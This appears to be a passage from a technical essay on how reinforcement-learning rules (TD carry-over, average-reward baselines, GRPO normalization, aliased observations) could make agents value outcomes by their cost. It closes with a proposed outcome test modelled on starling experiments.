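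The monkeys' behaviour on the last trial did not differ between series. La Camera and Richmond attribute this to the curve that turns value into performance, which is nearly flat at high values. With the first monkey's fitted steepness of 3.6, the model's error rate on the last trial is about 2.7% in a series of one and 1.5% in a series of three, a gap too small to detect easily. The data therefore neither confirm nor rule out the model's prediction that the last cue's value is inflated. La Camera and Richmond propose testing this directly by offering monkeys a free choice between the last cue of a long series and that of a short one, at equal cost, as experimenters did with the starlings. Their model predicts a preference for the cue from the long series.

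The fit is weaker evidence for the carry-over term than it may seem. La Camera and Richmond call the rule heuristic and built it to reproduce the schedule length effect. Across the 24 monkeys, the fitted values of γ and σ were strongly anti-correlated (−0.82), so the data constrain their combination better than either alone. La Camera and Richmond also say a sunk-cost explanation is unlikely to be right, and suspect an emotional reaction to unrewarded cues plays a part.

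The model also does not reward cost as such. The term carries forward the value of the previous trial, and a cost lowers that value. Suppose the first trial of a series of two has an extra penalty c and the second has none. The last cue is then worth

V₂ = (1 − σc) / (1 − γσ)

With γ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3, this is 1.14 when c is 0, 1.07 when c is 0.2, and exactly 1 when c is 0.4. When c is above 0.4, the first trial has a negative value, and the carry-over makes the outcome look worse than it would with no first trial. An agent with this rule would overvalue outcomes that follow many mildly costly steps and undervalue those that follow very costly ones. To detect this, an experimenter would have to vary the number of steps and the cost per step separately.

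Standard deep reinforcement-learning agents have no such carry-over term. Their targets contain the reward, the estimates for later states and sometimes a baseline for the present state. One published exception is *Temporal Regularization in Markov Decision Process* (2018), which smooths the estimate for a state with estimates for earlier states in the same trajectory. If such a method puts a weight β on the previous estimate and 1 − β on the next one, and discounts both by γ, it is La Camera and Richmond's rule with γ(1 − β) in place of γ and γβ in place of σ. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.2, the last cue before a reward of 1 would be worth about 1.19 in a series of two. The paper describes the resulting bias as a tradeoff for smoother estimates, so an agent trained this way might show a length effect that nobody intended.

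Effort may also change how much people learn from rewards and disappointments. Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, asked volunteers to choose repeatedly between two images by squeezing a handle. One image required 5% of their maximum force and the other 44%, and each image paid off with a probability of 0.7 or 0.3 that changed without warning. For the 19 people who took a placebo, the best-fitting model had a learning rate that depended on the force they had just used, so that after using more force they learned more from rewards and less from disappointments. For the 23 people who took a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, a model without this dependence fitted better.

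A rule like this inflates the value of some outcomes that take effort. If an outcome pays 1 with probability p, and the learning rates are α₊ after a reward and α₋ after a disappointment, the estimate settles on average at

V = p·α₊ / (p·α₊ + (1 − p)·α₋)

With the placebo group's average parameters and p = 0.7, the low-effort image settles at a value of about 0.70 and the high-effort one at about 0.72. If the reward is certain (p = 1), both settle at exactly 1. The effect therefore needs uncertain rewards, and it is small with these parameters. Standard deep learners do not scale their learning rate by effort. If a designer built this mechanism into an agent, an outcome test with guaranteed rewards would miss it.

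### Baselines that differ between contexts

Some agents judge a reward against what they usually get. In a task that never ends, a designer can train the agent to maximize its average reward per step, written ρ, instead of a discounted sum. Values are then relative to that average:

V(s) = E[ r − ρ + V(s′) ]

Suppose an agent repeats a five-step cycle in one context and a twenty-step cycle in another, and the last step of each cycle gives a reward of 10. If the agent tracks the average reward per step, ρ, separately for each context, ρ is 10/5 = 2 in the first and 10/20 = 0.5 in the second. With the value at the start of each cycle set to zero, the cue one step before the reward is worth 10 − 2 = 8 in the short cycle and 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 in the long one. In a new choice between the two cues, the agent would prefer the one from the long cycle.

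A penalty on every step doesn't change these figures, because it lowers the final reward and the average by the same amount, but a penalty on only the earlier steps does. For example, two five-step cycles might both end in a reward of 10, one with no costs and the other with a cost of 1 on each of the first four steps. Their averages are 2 and 1.2, so the last cues are worth 8 and 8.8. In this case, the value of the outcome rises with the cost of reaching it.

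The size of the gap depends partly on convention, because relative values are defined only up to a constant within each context. If the values in each cycle average zero instead of starting from zero, the cues in the five-step and twenty-step cycles are worth 4 and 4.75, which halves the gap but keeps its sign.

The gap between the two cues' values disappears when both cycles share one average reward. An agent that alternates between the cycles earns 20 every 25 steps, so ρ is 0.8. Both cues lead to the same reward and then to the same situation, so both are worth 9.2 plus the same constant.

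People seem to use separate reference points to some extent. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned about pairs of symbols. In one pair, the better symbol gave 10 cents with 75% probability. In another, the worse symbol gave €1 with 25% probability, worth more than three times as much on average. When the experimenters later offered all the symbols in new combinations, people chose the 10-cent symbol 71% of the time and the €1 symbol 41% of the time. The model that fitted best mixed the absolute reward with a reward rescaled to its context. The contexts differed in reward, not effort, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that costs feed into it.

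Most deep agents maximize a discounted return or the return of a finite episode, and do not track an average reward. Their baseline is the critic's estimate of a state's value, and only the policy update uses it, subtracting it from the credit for every action in that state. On average, this does not change which actions become more likely relative to the others, and the critic's estimate still converges to the TD fixed point.

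### Dividing by the spread of a group

Many developers train language models without a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another. The credit for an answer, called its advantage, is

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

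Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the mean is the same as comparing each answer with the average of the others, apart from a constant factor that the learning rate absorbs. They find that the division, not the subtraction, changes what the model is trained to maximize.

Suppose a prompt has a solution worth 10 that takes two steps, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Half of the answers in the prompt's group succeed and score 8, and the other half quit immediately and score 0. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 4, so successes get an advantage of (8 − 4)/4 = 1 and quits get −1. On a second prompt, the solution takes nine steps and everything else is the same. A success scores 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so successes again get 1 and quits −1. Without dividing by the standard deviation,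 the advantages would be 4 and −4 on the first prompt and 0.5 and −0.5 on the second. The division makes training reinforce the nine-step success as strongly as the two-step one.

Two other papers describe the same algebra in settings with no step costs. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that with two answers per prompt, rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

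If k of the G answers succeed at equal cost and the rest quit at once, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), provided that success scores more than quitting. This advantage depends on the success rate but not on the cost. With eight answers, a lone success gets an advantage of 2.65, and each of seven successes gets 0.38. If costly tasks are also harder, each success on them gets a stronger push than a success on an easy task, which might look like a preference for what was hard to get. But failures on the hard task are pushed in the opposite direction, and the total size of the pushes across the group is the same for one success in eight as for seven.

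*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this uneven weighting of prompts a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes a variant that leaves the division out. Bay and Yearick measured the bias on the recorded success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems. The division raised the share of the training signal that goes to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

The division removes the size of a cost, but it does not inflate the outcome. If the solution took eleven steps, a success would score −1 against 0 for quitting, so successes would get an advantage of −1 and training would push the model to quit, as it should. Cost still counts within a group. If four answers to one prompt score 8, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.72, −0.37, −0.67 and −0.67, so training favors the two-step success over the nine-step one.

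Ignoring the size of the cost does harm when a model cannot tell its prompts apart well and learns one general tendency to continue or quit. Suppose continuing gains 1 on 60% of prompts and loses 4 on the other 40%. The average is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the model should quit. But if half of each group continues, the division turns every gain into +1 and every loss into −1, and the net push is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 towards continuing. An experimenter could mistake this for a sunk-cost effect. With the signs reversed, the same model would quit when it should continue.

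GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, computed from the reward for the whole answer, so early costs affect the credit for late tokens. In the group of four above, the nine-step success has a negative advantage, which makes its correct last step less likely. This effect is mostly noise, because the earlier costs cancel over many answers, at least when the groups are large. An agent that quit after eight steps would score −8, compared with 1 for finishing, and the difference of 9 is exactly what the last step is worth.

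The division could still affect an outcome test. Suppose a policy gives each outcome a score, compares it with a fixed score of zero for quitting, and later uses the same scores to choose between outcomes. Without the division, the two-step outcome's score rises faster, because finishing that route beats quitting by 8, while finishing the nine-step route beats it by 1. When the two-step outcome's score reaches 1.6, the nine-step outcome's score is only about 0.25. Given a choice between them, the policy would then pick the two-step outcome about 80% of the time. With the division, both scores rise together and the policy would pick each outcome equally often, so neither version of the rule favours the nine-step outcome.

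Normalizing the reward and the cost separately, as Liu, Dong and colleagues propose, does not restore the size of the cost in this example. Successes get +1 for being right and −1 for having used steps, whether they took two steps or nine. These cancel if weighted equally, so the result depends on the weights the designer gives each part.

Normalization can change the final policy a model learns. In an experiment with a bonus for diverse answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated that the division in normalization should move the final policy by up to 0.19, and a 9-billion-parameter language model came within 0.01 of the calculated values. This result supports this kind of calculation but doesn't test the effect of costs, because the reward depended on the other answers in the group and a step penalty does not.

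The table gives derived predictions of how a costly route affects the value of the outcome at its end, assuming the agent observes everything.

| Learning rule | Effect on the outcome's value | Found in standard deep agents? |
|---|---|---|
| TD or TD(λ), fully trained, separate estimates | None | Yes, as an ideal |
| TD, undertrained, starting estimate too low | Lower | Yes |
| TD, undertrained, starting estimate too high | Higher | Yes |
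| Maximum over noisy estimates | Higher, if choices remain | Yes, in Q-learning |
| Shared feature that tracks closeness to the goal | Lower | Possible |
| Shared feature that tracks steps taken | Higher | Possible |
| Carry-over from the previous state | Higher after a state with positive value, lower after a negative one | No |
| Learning rate that depends on effort | Higher if the reward is uncertain, otherwise none | No |
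| Separate average reward for each context | Higher | Rarely |
| One shared average reward | None | Rarely |
| Critic or group mean as baseline | None once trained; can be lower before | Yes |
| Group mean, then division by the standard deviation | None, but the size of the cost drops out between prompts | Yes, in GRPO |

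## Checking what the agent can observe: how aliased states make spent cost look like value

The fixed points in the last section contain no past costs because the agents there observed everything that mattered. Many agents do not. They learn an average value for aliased situations, which they can't tell apart, and that average depends on how often each situation came up in training. If the amount already spent is correlated with the agent's actual situation, this average can produce choices that resemble a sunk-cost effect, or values that rise with the cost of the route.

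### A time limit the agent cannot see

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, used a small grid to show the effect of a hidden time limit. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move has a step cost of 1, and staying put has none. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. The agent learned Q-values with one-step updates and a discount factor of 0.99, taking random actions during training. It observed its cell but not how many steps it had left.

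Ignore the smaller goal and count cells from the larger one. From the first cell, a move to the goal always earns 50 − 1 = 49. From any cell further out, the agent may be on its first, second or third step, each about equally often. On the first two, the update target includes the estimate for the next cell. On the third, the episode ends and the target is just the penalty of −1. The estimate for a cell d steps from the goal therefore settles at

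V(d) = ⅔·(−1 + 0.99·V(d−1)) + ⅓·(−1) = −1 + 0.66·V(d−1)

Starting from 49, this gives about 31, 20 and 12 for the second, third and fourth cells. The fourth cell should be worth nothing, because the goal is four moves away and an episode lasts three. Its estimate is positive because one-step updates join pieces of different episodes, so value passes back from the goal along a route that no single episode covers. In some episodes the agent moves from the fourth cell to the third with a step to spare, and in others it does the same from the third to the second.

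The table compares these estimates with the true values. The last column gives the average full return for an agent that always heads for the larger goal and passes through each cell equally often with three, two and one steps left.

| Steps to the larger goal | Best value, 3 steps left | Best value, 2 left | Best value, 1 left | One-step estimate | Average full return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
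| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | −2.0 |

The estimates are too low early in an episode and too high late. Suppose the third cell also offers a reward of 15 for quitting. The agent should continue with three steps left and quit with two or one. Its estimate for continuing is 19.7 regardless of the steps left, so it always continues. Late in the episode, it keeps taking steps towards a goal that it can no longer reach, which looks like the Concorde fallacy even though the number of steps already taken has no effect on its choice. An experimenter who compares the agent with the optimal policy will see excess persistence only after the agent has spent some steps, but will find no difference between the agent's own choices at different amounts of spent cost.

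In an outcome test, a hidden step limit would tend to bias the agent against the costly outcome. Suppose two corridors each end in a reward of 10, with a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting. The cell two steps from either goal should be worth 8. If the agent often wastes steps in the longer corridor, so that it has only one step left in 30% of its visits to that corridor's cell, its estimate for the cell falls to −1 + 0.7 × 9 = 5.3. In a later test with plenty of time, the agent would prefer the outcome of the shorter corridor.

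Methods that learn from full returns avoid leaking value to out-of-reach cells. An episode that passes through the fourth cell never collects the 50, so the average return from there cannot include it. But these methods still average over the number of steps left, as the third row of the table shows. With a quitting reward of 15, an agent that learned from full returns would quit at the third cell, since continuing returns 14.3 on average. That is the best single choice for an agent that can't see the time, but it is wrong whenever three steps are left. Pardo and colleagues give a more extreme example with two states. In the first, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1, and every later step in the second gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to jump on the last step, which no learning method can find if the agent cannot tell when that is.

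Pardo and colleagues propose two remedies for different tasks. If the time limit is part of the task, the designer should add the remaining time to the agent's observations. In the grid, the agent then goes to the closest goal when it has time and stays put when it does not. On a simulated one-legged robot with a limit of 300 steps, an agent that observed the time learned to lunge forward just before the end to gain extra distance. On a pole-balancing task, its value estimates correctly fell as the limit approached, while the standard agent learned a constant estimate.

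If the limit is only a convenience for training, the designer should keep bootstrapping when time runs out, using r + γV(s′) as the target there too. The first four cells are then worth 49, 47.5, 46.0 and 44.6, and the agent always heads for the larger goal. With this method, the one-legged robot learned to hop for at least a million steps from training episodes of only 200 steps. But it would be a mistake in a study of budgets, because the agent would learn the values of a task without a budget.

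Aliasing also makes the estimates depend on how the agent behaves. If an agent stays in its starting cell for a whole episode of T steps, the episode ends there on one step in T, but if it always leaves at once, the episode never ends there. A change in behaviour can therefore change the learned value of a place that has not itself changed.

### How large the error can get

An aliased value estimate can make an agent use too much effort even when a good policy is available to it. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) works out a case exactly. The agent observes a quantity v and tries to hold it near zero while a hidden variable keeps pushing it away. The agent is penalized for v² and for the square of the force it applies. The best policy that uses only the current v applies a force of about 1.65 times v. Its penalty is 10.4% higher than that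 of the best possible controller, which also uses past observations to estimate the hidden variable.

A standard actor-critic agent does not settle on that policy. Its critic can represent the true values exactly, but the coefficient it learns for how the cost of being away from zero rises with v² is 16.7, about fifteen times the true value of 1.11. The hidden variable keeps restoring the deviations that the agent removes, so large values of v seem to persist, and the critic can only attribute this to v. The actor therefore applies more force. Its expected update reaches zero at a force of about 24.8 times v, where the cost is 35% higher than under the best policy available to it.

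Gözel also started six training runs at the best policy. All six moved away from it, and after 1.2 million steps the agents were pushing nearly three times too hard. The runs had not reached the predicted resting point, and Gözel does not claim to prove that they would. Past effort plays no part in this agent's choices, although the overspending alone could suggest a sunk-cost effect. In Gözel's deep-learning experiments, giving the agent a memory of past observations did not help, but making it look further ahead before bootstrapping did.

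A general bound on the critic's error depends in the same way on how far the agent looks ahead. It comes from *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025), which corrects and extends Cayci and colleagues' earlier analysis of critics that are linear in their features. One term in the bound comes from aliasing. It depends on the gap between two probability distributions over the true states, one based on the agent's whole history and the other only on what the agent currently keeps. The gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. In the grid with two goals, the history fixes the number of steps left, while the cell alone gives each of three possibilities a probability of one third, so the gap is ⅔.

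If the gap has a constant size δ and the critic bootstraps after m steps, the aliasing term is

2δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^m))

With γ = 0.9, moving from one-step to ten-step updates makes the bound about 6.5 times smaller. But the bound is too loose to predict the error in a real experiment. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, and a gap of only 0.05 gives a one-step bound of 10.

The bound is more useful for showing what removes the error. Lambrechts and colleagues prove that the aliasing term disappears if the critic observes the true state during training, even if the policy does not. In a simulator, a designer can therefore give the critic the number of steps left and withhold it from the policy. However, a different error, from fitting the policy's update to the better-informed critic, may grow. The policy also still has to choose one action for situations that look alike,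 so in the example with a quitting reward of 15 it would quit at the third cell every time.

### Spent cost as evidence about a forgotten value

Hidden time limits distort values without making the agent respond to what it has spent, but an agent does respond if that amount is evidence about something it can no longer observe. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, model an investor who decides whether to start a project after learning its value X and its starting cost. When the investor later learns the completion cost, they have forgotten X and remember only the starting cost. The best policy is to complete the project if the completion cost is below the average X of the projects the investor would have started at that starting cost. The investor is choosier when the starting cost is higher, so this average is higher too. Baliga and Ely prove that if X is independent of the starting cost,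 and X and the completion cost vary continuously, a higher starting cost makes completion more likely.

Suppose X is 4 or 12, the starting cost is 0 or 5, and the completion cost is 1 or 10, all independent and equally likely. When starting is free, the agent should start every project. X then averages 8 across started projects, so the agent should complete if the completion cost is 1 and quit if it is 10, which earns 3.5 on average. When starting costs 5, a project with X = 4 gives a net loss even if the completion cost is 1. The agent should start only the projects with X = 12 and complete them at either completion cost, which earns 12 − 5 − 5.5 = 1.5 on average.

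The best policy therefore pays 10 to finish after spending 5, but refuses to pay 10 after spending nothing. The remaining cost is the same in both cases, so a persistence test would show a sunk-cost effect. The agent is still forward-looking, since it uses the starting cost only as evidence about X. That evidence is reliable only as long as the agent chooses which projects to start. If an experimenter assigns projects at random, X also averages 8 after a starting cost of 5, and an agent that still pays 10 to finish loses 2 on average.

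The sunk-cost effect depends on how much more selective a higher starting cost makes the agent. If the lower starting cost were 1 instead of 0, the best policy at that cost would be to start only the projects with X = 12 and always complete them. This earns 2.75 on average, compared with 2.5 for starting every project and completing only those with the low completion cost. The agent should then be willing to finish at a cost of 10 after either starting cost, and the sunk-cost effect disappears. This can happen because X has only two possible values here, so a higher starting cost need not change which projects the agent starts.

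A high starting cost can also tend to go with a lower X, which should make the investor less willing to finish. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect. In one of their examples, X averages 1/c, where c is the starting cost, and the completion cost averages 1. Solving their equations shows that the investor should pay at most about 5.2 to finish when c is 0.25, 2.9 when c is 1, and 5.2 again when c is 4. The investor's willingness to finish therefore falls and then rises as the starting cost increases, so a test with only two levels of spent cost could find an effect in either direction or none.

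Whether a reinforcement-learning agent would learn this habit depends on its update rule. With one-step updates, the target for starting a project is minus the starting cost plus the estimated value of the next state. If the agent cannot observe X after it starts, the next state looks the same whether X was 4 or 12, so the agent can't learn to start only the good projects. In the example, starting at a cost of 5 would seem to be worth −5 + 3.5 = −1.5 for every project, so the agent would stop starting projects at that cost. An agent that learns from full returns finds that projects with X = 12 are worth starting and those with X = 4 are not, and it then learns to complete at 10. With TD(λ), an agent that initially starts every project would begin to prefer the good ones at a starting cost of 5 only if λ is above 0.75. The full returns that prevent the leakage in the grid therefore also allow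 an agent to learn this response to spent cost.

Showing the agent the time can have a similar result. When the step limit is fixed, the agent can work out how many steps it has spent from how many are left. If it chose its route for a reason it can no longer observe, the time is evidence about that reason.

Baliga and Ely tested 100 business students on a version with X of 7 or 12, starting costs of 1 or 6 and completion costs of 1 or 10. For each project, the students saw two candidate values of X and learned which one was real. They decided whether to start each of 20 projects before returning to complete any of them. When they returned, they saw the two candidates again without being told which was real, so they had to rely on memory unless the candidates were the same.

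When both candidates were 12 and completing cost 10, subjects completed 90% of the projects that had cost 1 to start and 58% of those that had cost 6. This sunk-cost effect runs opposite to the Concorde fallacy, and the model predicts no effect here. When the candidates differed, the completion rates were 34% and 43%, so the direction reversed as the model predicts, but this difference is not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.18). The 41-point difference between the two conditions' effects is significant, but it depends on treating the unexplained effect in the first condition as a baseline. Among subjects who always completed when they knew X was 12, the rates were 32% and 50% (p = 0.06).

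The evidence that people use spent cost in this way is therefore moderate. It is also far from the model's optimum, in which subjects who could not remember X would have completed every project that cost 6 to start and none that cost 1. For artificial agents, the prediction comes from the model and the arithmetic above. (The same selection can make an agent that remembers X perfectly look biased in records of its past choices, if the person analysing them can't observe X.)

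### A need the agent cannot see

The starlings valued food more when work had depleted them. An artificial agent could acquire a similar preference if its reward depends on how much it needs something.

Suppose a robot starts each episode with a full battery of 10 units and uses one unit per step. A charging station fills the battery and gives a reward equal to the number of units added. A red light marks a station two steps from the start, and a green light marks one nine steps away. The robot earns 2 at the red light and 9 at the green one. If it observes the lights but not its battery, it learns a value of 2 for red and 9 for green. An experimenter then places the robot midway between the two lights, with its battery set so that it will reach either one with five units missing. Either station would now give a reward of 5, but the robot chooses green. Like the starlings, it puts a higher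 value on the outcome that took more work to reach in training.

Further learning might not correct this. Each time the robot chooses green it earns 5, so its estimate for green falls from 9 towards 5. If it always takes the higher estimate, it will never try red, so its estimate for red will stay at 2 and it will choose green forever. If it sometimes explores, it will eventually learn that red also earns 5.

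The result does not change if the robot also receives a penalty of 1 for each unit it uses. Both routes then have a total return of 0 (−2 + 2 and −9 + 9). But the penalties come before the robot reaches the light, so they are not part of the light's value, which is still 2 or 9.

This preference can arise only if the reward depends on need. If each station added a single unit of charge, both would give a reward of 1 and the preference would disappear. If need instead grew with the square of the missing charge, one unit would reduce need by 81 − 64 = 17 after the long route and by 4 − 1 = 3 after the short one, and the preference would return. In the standard task with a step penalty, the goal gives a reward of 10 however the agent reached it, so hidden need cannot explain an effect there.

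Letting the robot observe its battery is necessary but may not be enough. In training, the green light always appears with nine units missing and the red light with two. A network can therefore predict the reward perfectly from either the battery or the light alone, and the training data don't show which one determines the reward. The designer also has to vary the starting charge, so that the robot sees each light at many battery levels.

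### Measuring aliasing with two value estimates

One-step updates and full returns disagree about the third and fourth cells in the grid. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turn this disagreement into a measure. They estimate Q for the same policy twice, using TD(λ) with two different values of λ, and define the λ-discrepancy as

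Λ = ‖ Q(λ₁) − Q(λ₂) ‖

where the double bars stand for the overall size of the difference across the observations and actions that the agent meets. With λ = 0 the method uses one-step updates, which assume that the observation is a Markov state. With λ = 1 it uses full returns, which do not. In the grid, the two estimates differ by about 5.3 at the third cell and 14.0 at the fourth.

Their main example is a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a blue or a red square at the start, walks down a corridor of identical squares, and at the junction must turn one way if the first square was blue and the other way if it was red. Suppose the correct turn earns a reward of 1, the wrong turn earns 0, and the agent makes the "blue" turn two thirds of the time whatever it saw. Full returns give the blue start a value of ⅔ and the red start ⅓. One-step updates pass both values through the same corridor squares,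 where they blend, so both starts get a value of ½.

Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if each observation can come from only one underlying state. They also prove that if the discrepancy is above zero for at least one policy, it is above zero for almost every policy. In that case, a policy chosen at random would reveal the aliasing with probability one, so an experimenter does not need to search for a special policy. In the T-maze, the discrepancy grew as Allen and colleagues made the observations more ambiguous.

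The measure can be zero even when the agent needs memory. Allen and colleagues describe a task in which the agent sees two colours in turn, then must go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. The agent has to remember both colours, but the average return after any single colour is zero, so both estimates are zero for every policy. Adding a small random memory to the agent almost always produced a discrepancy. The theorems apply only to converged value estimates, and a discrepancy shows that the agent needs memory but not what it needs to remember.

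The discrepancy is zero at the second cell of the grid because both estimates are 31.3, even though the cell's true value is 47.5 or 0 depending on the time left. An experimenter should therefore compute the discrepancy over the whole task, not only in the state where the agent makes the test choice.

In the investment example, full returns and one-step updates give different values at the starting decision. When starting is free and the agent completes only if completion costs 1, the value of starting under full returns is 5.5 for X = 12 and 1.5 for X = 4, while one-step updates give 3.5 for both. The two methods agree at the completion decision because the next step ends the episode.

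In the charging robot's training, each light always appears with the same battery level, so each observation corresponds to one underlying state and the discrepancy is zero. The observations become ambiguous only when the experimenter changes the battery level in the test. A discrepancy of zero in training therefore does not rule out a preference for the costlier outcome.

| What the agent cannot observe | How it can look like a sunk-cost effect | Does the λ-discrepancy reveal it in training? |
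|---|---|---|
| Steps left before a time limit | The agent continues towards goals it can no longer reach | Yes, in cells from which time often runs out |
| The value of a project it has started | The agent persists more after a higher starting cost | Yes, at the starting decision |
| Its own level of need | The agent prefers the outcome of the costlier route | No, if each outcome always came with the same need |

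Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy as a training signal. They gave an agent a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and two value estimates with different λ. They trained the network to shrink the difference between the estimates while it learned the task. On four difficult tasks with hidden information, over 30 runs each, this agent did better than the same agent without the extra signal. In the largest version of a task in which a rover has to find and sample valuable rocks, the agents without the signal learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved, so a network that can remember will not necessarily learn to remember what matters.

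### Keeping time without a clock

Withholding a step counter from the agent rules out any influence of spent cost only if nothing else carries the same information. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent can count its own steps from the start of an episode. A recurrent network can do this by increasing a single internal number by a fixed amount at each step. A language model processes its earlier tokens along with each new one, so it too can in principle track how much it has written.

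A moving agent can tell how many steps it has taken without memory if its surroundings change as it goes. For example, an agent that always starts at one end of a corridor and never stops can infer the number of steps from its position. Pardo and colleagues mention forward distance as a similar clue in simulated running tasks, and suggest it as one reason agents without a clock often do fairly well. Many designers also give the agent its last few observations together. This short stack shows which way things are moving, but it shows elapsed time only if something in the scene changes steadily.

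Pardo and colleagues note that if every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random, an optimal policy can depend on time alone. A network trained on such a task may well learn features that track the number of steps taken. In the last section, features of this kind made the poorly fitting approximator's estimated value of continuing rise with every step.

Random starting positions break the link between position and elapsed steps, as do random delays, in which the agent waits in place for a varying number of steps. A recurrent agent could still count the delay, though. An experimenter can check what such an agent has kept by training a second model to predict the number of elapsed steps from the agent's recurrent state. Allen and colleagues similarly used the recurrent state of an agent playing the video game Pac-Man to reconstruct which dots were left in the maze, and so where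 the agent had already been. A successful reconstruction shows that information about the path is available to the agent, but not that the agent uses it when it chooses.

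## An experiment on whether costly paths raise the value of what they lead to

An outcome test for an agent can follow a design that biologists used on birds. In *Cost can increase preference in starlings* (2002), Kacelnik and Marsh made starlings fly back and forth before a coloured key would give them food. One colour came after 16 one-metre flights and another after 4, and the food was identical. The birds then chose between the two keys without having to fly first. Zentall (2013) reports in *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort* that 83% of them preferred the colour that had followed 16 flights. The energy explanation, described earlier, is that the work had depleted the birds. Zentall favours within-trial contrast, in which the value of a reward depends on how much better it is than the moment before it, so food is a bigger improvement after tiring work. In a rival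 theory, delay reduction, a signal gains more value the more it shortens the expected wait for food. The wait after the key lit up was a smaller part of the total when the bird had flown 16 times, so that colour would gain more value.

Later experiments don't settle which explanation is right, or how reliable the effect is outside starlings. Kacelnik and colleagues describe starlings that preferred the outcome that took more flying to reach, but had no preference when the outcomes differed only in waiting time, which fits the energy explanation. Results with pigeons are less consistent. Clement, Feltus and colleagues (2000), in *"Work ethic" in pigeons*, had birds peck a key either once or 20 times before a cue appeared, and the birds later chose the 20-peck cue 69.3% of the time. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli (2009), in *Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons*,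 gave their birds at least 60 extra training sessions, once with a procedure like the starlings', and found no significant preference. An experiment on artificial agents should therefore separate time from work and be able to distinguish a small effect from none.

### The task

Each training episode starts at the entrance of one of two corridors, chosen at random. The long corridor takes 16 steps and ends at a blue cue, and the short one takes 4 steps and ends at a red cue. From either cue, one more step gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With a penalty of 0.25 per step, the agent has accumulated a penalty of 4 when it reaches the blue cue and 1 when it reaches the red one. Both cues have a value of 10 − 0.25 = 9.75. The full return is 5.75 for the long route and 8.75 for the short one, so finishing either is worthwhile.

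The two cues never appear together in training. La Camera and Richmond show that in an ordinary choice task, their rule that carries value forward from the previous state predicts the same choices as standard TD learning, because both options receive the same amount from the state before the choice. The cues therefore need separate histories to reveal such a rule.

For the test, the experimenter freezes the agent's weights and places the agent in a new room, one step from both cues. Both choices now have the same cost and reward. Freezing the weights prevents the test from changing what it measures, and Bavard and colleagues gave people no feedback in their test phase for the same reason.

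A network that has seen only one cue at a time may respond arbitrarily to two. A policy would also have had no practice choosing between cues, and it learns by comparing actions. Clement and colleagues' pigeons avoided this problem because each of their training trials ended with a choice between a rewarded colour and an unrewarded one. To give the agent similar practice, half of the episodes show the blue or red cue next to one of four filler cues, worth 7, 9, 11 and 13, and let the agent take either. Each filler appears equally often after both corridors. Every cue also displays a bonus, a number between −2 and 2 that the environment adds to its reward. The bonuses average zero, and the test uses them to measure how strong a preference is.

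### What to vary

The experiment crosses three factors: how the agent pays, what it can observe, and how it learns.

The step penalty described above confounds time with total penalty, because the long corridor is both slower and more heavily penalized. An effort condition removes the difference in time by making both corridors eight steps long. Each step carries a penalty of 0.5 in one corridor and 0.125 in the other, and the step from the cue to the reward has no penalty, so the totals are again 4 and 1. Another condition keeps the corridor lengths of 16 and 4 steps but removes the penalty, so only time differs.

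In the budget condition, steps have no penalty, but the episode ends after 20 of them. Each corridor step has a 10% chance of leaving the agent where it was, so the agent reaches the same cue with different numbers of steps left.

The last condition gives the agent an energy store. Its battery starts full and loses one unit per step, and the reward depends on how many units, m, are missing when the agent collects it:

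reward = 10 + 0.1·(m − 11)

The agent's battery is missing 17 units at the end of the long route and 5 at the end of the short one, so the agent earns rewards of 10.6 and 9.4 respectively. In the test, the experimenter sets the battery so that 11 units will be missing at either cue, which makes both rewards exactly 10. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, ran a similar experiment on twelve birds. The birds learned about one key when hungry and another after eating. The food was the same for both, but they later preferred the key they had learned about when hungry.

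The observation factor has three levels. The agent sees a counter (of steps taken, budget left or charge left), has neither a counter nor a recurrent network, or has no counter but has a recurrent network with which it could keep count.

The learners are one-step value learning, an actor-critic agent whose critic learns from full returns, a policy-gradient method without a critic, and a method that maximizes average reward per step. The average-reward method needs a task that never ends, so the agent returns to a corridor entrance after each reward. This method also needs two versions, one that tracks a single average reward over both corridors and another that tracks a separate average for each.

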